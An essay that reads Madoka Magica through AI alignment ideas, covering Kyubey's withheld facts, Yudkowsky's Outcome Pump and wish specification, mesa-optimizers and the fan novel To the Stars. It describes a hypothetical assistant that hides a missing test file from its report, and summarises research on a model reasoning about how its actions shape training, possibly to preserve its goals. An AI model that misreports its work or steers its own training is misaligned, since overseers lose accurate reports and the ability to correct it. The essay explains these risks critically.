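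The charge of hypocrisy has some merit. Madoka presumably eats meat, and farm animals aren't granted a wish in return. But if farming is as bad as Kyubey implies, that makes farmers wrong too and doesn't excuse the Incubators. The comparison also weakens Kyubey's first argument, that the girls agreed. Farmers don't claim that their animals have consented, so if humans are livestock, the girls' agreement is irrelevant. Kyubey admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the Incubators recognise humans as sentient. Since they recognise that a girl can understand an offer and refuse it, they owe her the facts she would need to do so.

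### Omissions in AI models' reports

An AI system could also leave out something that its user would want to know. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to test a program, and the assistant can't run some of the tests because a file is missing. It lists the tests that passed and doesn't mention the file. The user may believe that the work is complete, even though every sentence in the report is true. The user could find out by asking, but has no reason to ask about a file that everyone assumed was there.

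The likeness doesn't go much further, because Kyubey knows which fact would put a girl off and gains a recruit by withholding it. The assistant in this example may have no plan to exploit the user. If it merely failed to report the problem, an instruction to volunteer bad news might help, but Kyubey would have a reason to disobey such an instruction.

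## Wishes that the granter cannot control

Kyubey hides the consequences of the contract, but it seems to grant the wish itself honestly. Every girl in the series gets what she asked for. Several of the wishes still turn out badly, and the last one harms Kyubey's own interests.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the essay LessWrong's commenters had in mind when they discussed Kyubey, explains how a wish can go wrong without the spiteful genie who is usually to blame in folklore.

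### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so its owner only ever experiences a history in which that outcome happened. The owner can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. Suppose the pump resets 99% of the time when a fair coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails:

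heads: 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005
tails: 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495

Tails is now 99 times as likely as heads.

In the essay's main example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. The pump can't process English, so you show it her photograph and set it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump steers away from any future in which you press its regret button, but a burning beam falls on you before you can press it.

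You could forbid explosions, but then she could fall from a window and break her neck. The instruction didn't say that you wanted her alive, unhurt and not terrified, or that you would have accepted the death of the family dog to save her, though probably not the death of a stranger. People rarely notice how much they leave out, because a human helper shares most of these preferences and would never think of blowing up the building. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A safe genie would have to share your values, and then you could ask it to do whatever you ought to wish for.

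The pump is less dangerous at mild settings than the story suggests, because an ordinary rescue is much more likely than an explosion to begin with. Suppose the chance of a rescue is one in ten, the chance of an explosion is one in a million, and the pump never resets after an explosion. If it resets after 99% of rescues, a rescue is still 1,000 times as likely as an explosion. If it resets after all but one in ten million rescues, an explosion is 100 times as likely as a rescue. The essay mentions settings about that extreme, for an owner who wants as much money as possible, so its warning applies best to a granter that optimizes very strongly for a high score.

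In a note from May 2024, Yudkowsky says that the essay is about how much would have to go into what a superintelligence wants, not whether it could understand or predict human values. Kyubey is a good example of the difference, since it knows from experience that girls object to losing their souls and takes the souls anyway.

### Kyoko's father and Sayaka's violinist

*Three Fables* recommends a scene in episode 7 as a bonus fable about the complexity of wishes. In it, Kyoko tells Sayaka about her father, a preacher whose church had expelled him. The family was close to starving, and Kyoko wished that people would listen to him. They came in crowds. When he found out that magic had brought them, he lost his mind and killed his wife, his younger daughter and himself.

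Kyubey granted Kyoko's wish as she stated it. She asked for people to listen to her father, but she wanted them to listen because they thought he was worth hearing. A full church would normally be good evidence that his preaching had persuaded people, just as distance from a burning building is normally good evidence of safety, but here magic brought the crowd without persuading them.

Better wording might not have saved Kyoko, because if she had wished for people to find her father's sermons convincing, magic would still have convinced them. A granter who shared her concerns might have found the family food, or asked how her father would feel if he learned the truth.

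Kyoko concludes that a magical girl should use magic only for herself, but there is little support for this in the essay. Its opening example, a wish for immortality drafted by the Open-Source Wish Project, is entirely self-interested and still needs clauses about how fast the wisher heals and how many days a year she may be ill.

Kyosuke, the boy Sayaka loves, was a gifted violinist until an accident ruined his hand. Sayaka wishes for the hand to heal, and it heals completely, so he plays again. In episode 3, Mami had asked her whether she wanted his dream to come true or wanted to be the person who made it come true, and Sayaka never quite settles the question. Kyosuke doesn't learn what she did for him, and her friend Hitomi tells her that she, too, loves him and is going to confess it to him.

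Sayaka misjudged what she wanted, or at least wanted two things and asked for one. The wording of her wish did no harm, so it is a weaker example of Yudkowsky's point than Kyoko's. Kyubey also caused much of the harm by not telling her what she would give up. She could have told Kyosuke how she felt, but by then she knew that her soul was no longer in her body, and she couldn't bear to ask him to love what she thought of as a corpse.

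Kyubey has little reason to twist a wish, since a girl whose wish works can later fall further into despair than one whose wish fails on the first day. A commenter in the *February 2012 Media Thread* asked, in rot13, whether Kyubey would grant immortality as Yudkowsky's unsafe genie would, by subverting the intent behind the wish, and answered "almost certainly not".

### Why nobody wishes away death or war

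The same commenter was more troubled by how small the wishes are. Mami wished to survive a crash. Immortality would have been a similar but strictly better wish, and if one girl could have it, she could presumably wish for everyone to have it. The commenter could excuse Mami because she was dying, and Kyoko and Homura because they were young and traumatised, but not Sayaka and Madoka, who had spent a long time thinking about what to wish for.

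One answer was that Kyubey exaggerates. It offers the girls anything they like, but the size of a wish depends on the girl's potential, so it would have to turn most girls down if they asked for the end of death. Another commenter reached a similar view while thinking about writing fan fiction, because unlimited wishes made a plausible history impossible. Over thousands of years, some devout girl would surely have wished for her religion to conquer all the others. The wishes we see look more like recovering from cancer or winning the lottery.

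Others thought that the Incubators simply avoid girls who would exploit the offer. The objection was that a girl needs no special cunning to think of asking for world peace. Some invented figures show how good the screening would have to be. Suppose a million girls have made contracts, and one in a thousand was inclined to ask for something on that scale. Screening that caught 99% of those thousand girls would still have let ten through.

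A limit set by potential explains the missing miracles better, and the series supports it because Kyubey links what Madoka could wish for to her unusual potential. One commenter was certain that Kyubey also tells somebody that wishes can't normally raise the dead, but another doubted it and asked for the source, and nobody in the thread identified the scene. Screening might still matter for wishes that start small. One commenter gave the example of a girl who wishes for nanotechnology. She first receives a thimbleful of nanomachines, which might not take much power to grant, but they later turn humanity into grey goo.

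Homura's wish is awkward for both theories. Time travel seems a very large power to give an ordinary girl, and she had already said what she wanted when Kyubey made the offer, so the wish can't have surprised it. A defender of the screening theory suggested that most girls in her position would have broken down, and put the odds against any given girl getting through a loop without despairing at about ten to one. If the chance were one in ten each time, only one girl in ten billion would get through ten loops, which is fewer than one on the whole Earth. Urobuchi has said that Homura goes through nearly a hundred. The odds can't really stay the same, and the defender expected later loops to be easier. Still, it is believable that Kyubey thought the wish was safe to grant, and it did keep beating her month after month.

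### How Madoka's wish ended the witch system

The bet failed because the loops increased Madoka's potential. In the first timeline, according to an audio drama released with the series, she used her wish to save a cat. Her character hardly changed after that, but by the last timeline she had enough potential to change the laws of the universe.

One commenter couldn't remember whether the effect really accumulated, or whether Homura was "just acting as an Outcome Pump", discarding every universe in which Madoka happened to be too weak to save the day. Kyubey's explanation in episode 11 favours accumulation. Homura still resembles an Outcome Pump, though, because she resets time whenever she loses Madoka, and the history she ends up with satisfies that rule in a way she would never have chosen. Madoka hasn't been killed or become a witch, but she is no longer a person Homura can meet.

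Madoka asks to erase the witches of every universe with her own hands. She purifies each soul gem that is about to go dark, so no girl becomes a witch and releases the energy the Incubators collect. The wish also covers the past, so the Incubators lose every harvest they have taken from a witch's birth. They had been willing to abandon the Earth once Madoka filled their quota, so they could accept losing future girls, but they had not allowed for losing the energy from earlier ones.

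Madoka's wish would be dangerous as an instruction to the Outcome Pump, which could prevent every witch by wiping out humanity or by killing each girl as soon as she made a contract. The wish may be safe because it specifies that Madoka will carry it out with her own hands. Somebody with the wisher's values therefore decides how to do it, which is close to the only kind of genie Yudkowsky would trust.

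Commenters in the 2012 thread disagreed about whether Madoka could have done better. One called the wish "pretty optimal", because it broke the rule that hope and despair must cancel out and left a universe that both humans and Incubators could improve. Another pointed out that the new world is nearly identical to the old one. Magical girls still risk their lives, as they do in a normal magical girl series, and ordinary people notice no difference. In this commenter's view, the wish only brings that world up to the level of ours, "complete with all its death and misery".

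The best reply was that choosing the right wish may not be enough, because the girl also has to feel strongly about it. Human feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of people who suffer, so Madoka might have understood that ending all death would do more good and still not have cared about it intensely enough. She did care that much about magical girls, because she had watched her friends suffer for weeks and Kyubey had just shown her others from throughout human history. Kyubey was trying to defend the Incubators, but it may have given her the strength of feeling she needed to defeat them.

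Someone else recalled a rule that a wish can contain only one proposition, which would have prevented Madoka from also asking for everyone to live forever. The pump gives another reason for restraint. An empty universe would satisfy "Let nobody suffer," even though that wish sounds kinder than one about witches.

### Are magical girls mesa-optimizers?

The third fable in *Three Fables of Magical Girls and Longtermism* is about Kyubey's side of this disaster. It calls the contract "atomic", a programming term for an operation that happens completely or not at all. Kyubey can't stop halfway, and the wish comes true "whether he likes it or not". The narrator then hopes, with heavy irony, that the girls' goal will turn out to match Kyubey's. According to a picture caption, Kyubey fails at "Magical-Girl-Boxing", a joke about AI boxing, which means confining a powerful AI so that it can affect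 the world only through a few controlled channels.

The series doesn't state the rule so clearly. Kyubey protests when it hears Madoka's wish, but the wish goes through anyway. One of the 2012 commenters imagined Kyubey refusing the same wish from the original Madoka for "insufficient juice". Kyubey may be able to refuse a girl with too little potential but unable to stop one with enough, which would be consistent with both.

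Kyubey had at least some warning, since in episode 8 it tells Madoka that she might even become an all-powerful god. It is odd, then, that Kyubey never suggests a wish to end entropy, which would have solved the Incubators' problem. One commenter inferred that the Incubators didn't believe a wish could rewrite the universe's rules, or they would have tried it themselves. If so, Kyubey used Madoka's power as a selling point without thinking through what she might do with it.

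A mesa-optimizer, though, gets its goal from the training process. The usual comparison is evolution, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants but produced people who want sex, company and interesting work, and who use contraception.

Nothing like this happens to Madoka. She cared about her friends before she met Kyubey, and he never shaped her goals. If the Incubators do prefer trusting girls, that would slightly resemble training, but they would still be choosing among minds that already exist. Homura's loops change how much Madoka can do but barely affect what she wants. So the scene better illustrates the simpler mistake of giving irrevocable power to an agent whose goals differ from yours.

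A current case is closer to the original concept. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of the safety lab Apollo Research found that a language model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions could influence its training and the behaviour of future models. In their examples, the model seems to believe it is protecting goals its developers want, but Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could let a model preserve misaligned goals.

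### A wish that made AI alignment possible

In Hieronym's fan novel *To the Stars*, a girl's wish helps solve the alignment problem. Before the wish, people build thinking machines by following recipes that nobody understands. One machine gets people killed in what becomes known as the Pretoria Scandal. It understands that humans disapprove of what it did but never understands why. Yudkowsky's 2024 note describes much the same gap between predicting human values and having them.

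The next night, the computer scientist Vladimir Volokhov has the insight that coincides with the wish, while working late with Laplace, the AI in his laboratory. In the novel's solution, AIs design further AIs within a framework that mathematically corrects errors, until the design stops changing.

By the essay's argument, wishing directly for a friendly AI should be as dangerous as any other wish, because the granter would have to know what the word "friendly" leaves out. The girl's exact words are unknown, but her wish put an idea in a scientist's head. Volokhov and Laplace then spent another year working through the idea and looking for mistakes. A wish that changed the world overnight would have left no time for that.

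The machines help to run Governance, the novel's half-AI government, which the blogger alicemaz describes as a "mostly benevolent leviathan". It gives its citizens homes, food and very long lives, but like Kyubey, it withholds information. Official guidelines in the first chapter of *To the Stars* forbid middle-school teachers to tell pupils anything about the Incubator system beyond the curriculum until the pupils are past recruitment age, usually twenty. Teachers who break the rule lose their jobs.

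Governance is also the novel's link to dath ilan, Yudkowsky's fictional society. Yudkowsky tweeted that the influence extended to the name, "including the word itself", but he didn't mention the alignment wish, which a commenter described under Mini's post. In dath ilan's story, the leaders respond to dangerous technologies by slowing them down, extending surveillance and planning to move about a fifth of the world's smartest people onto a secret project.
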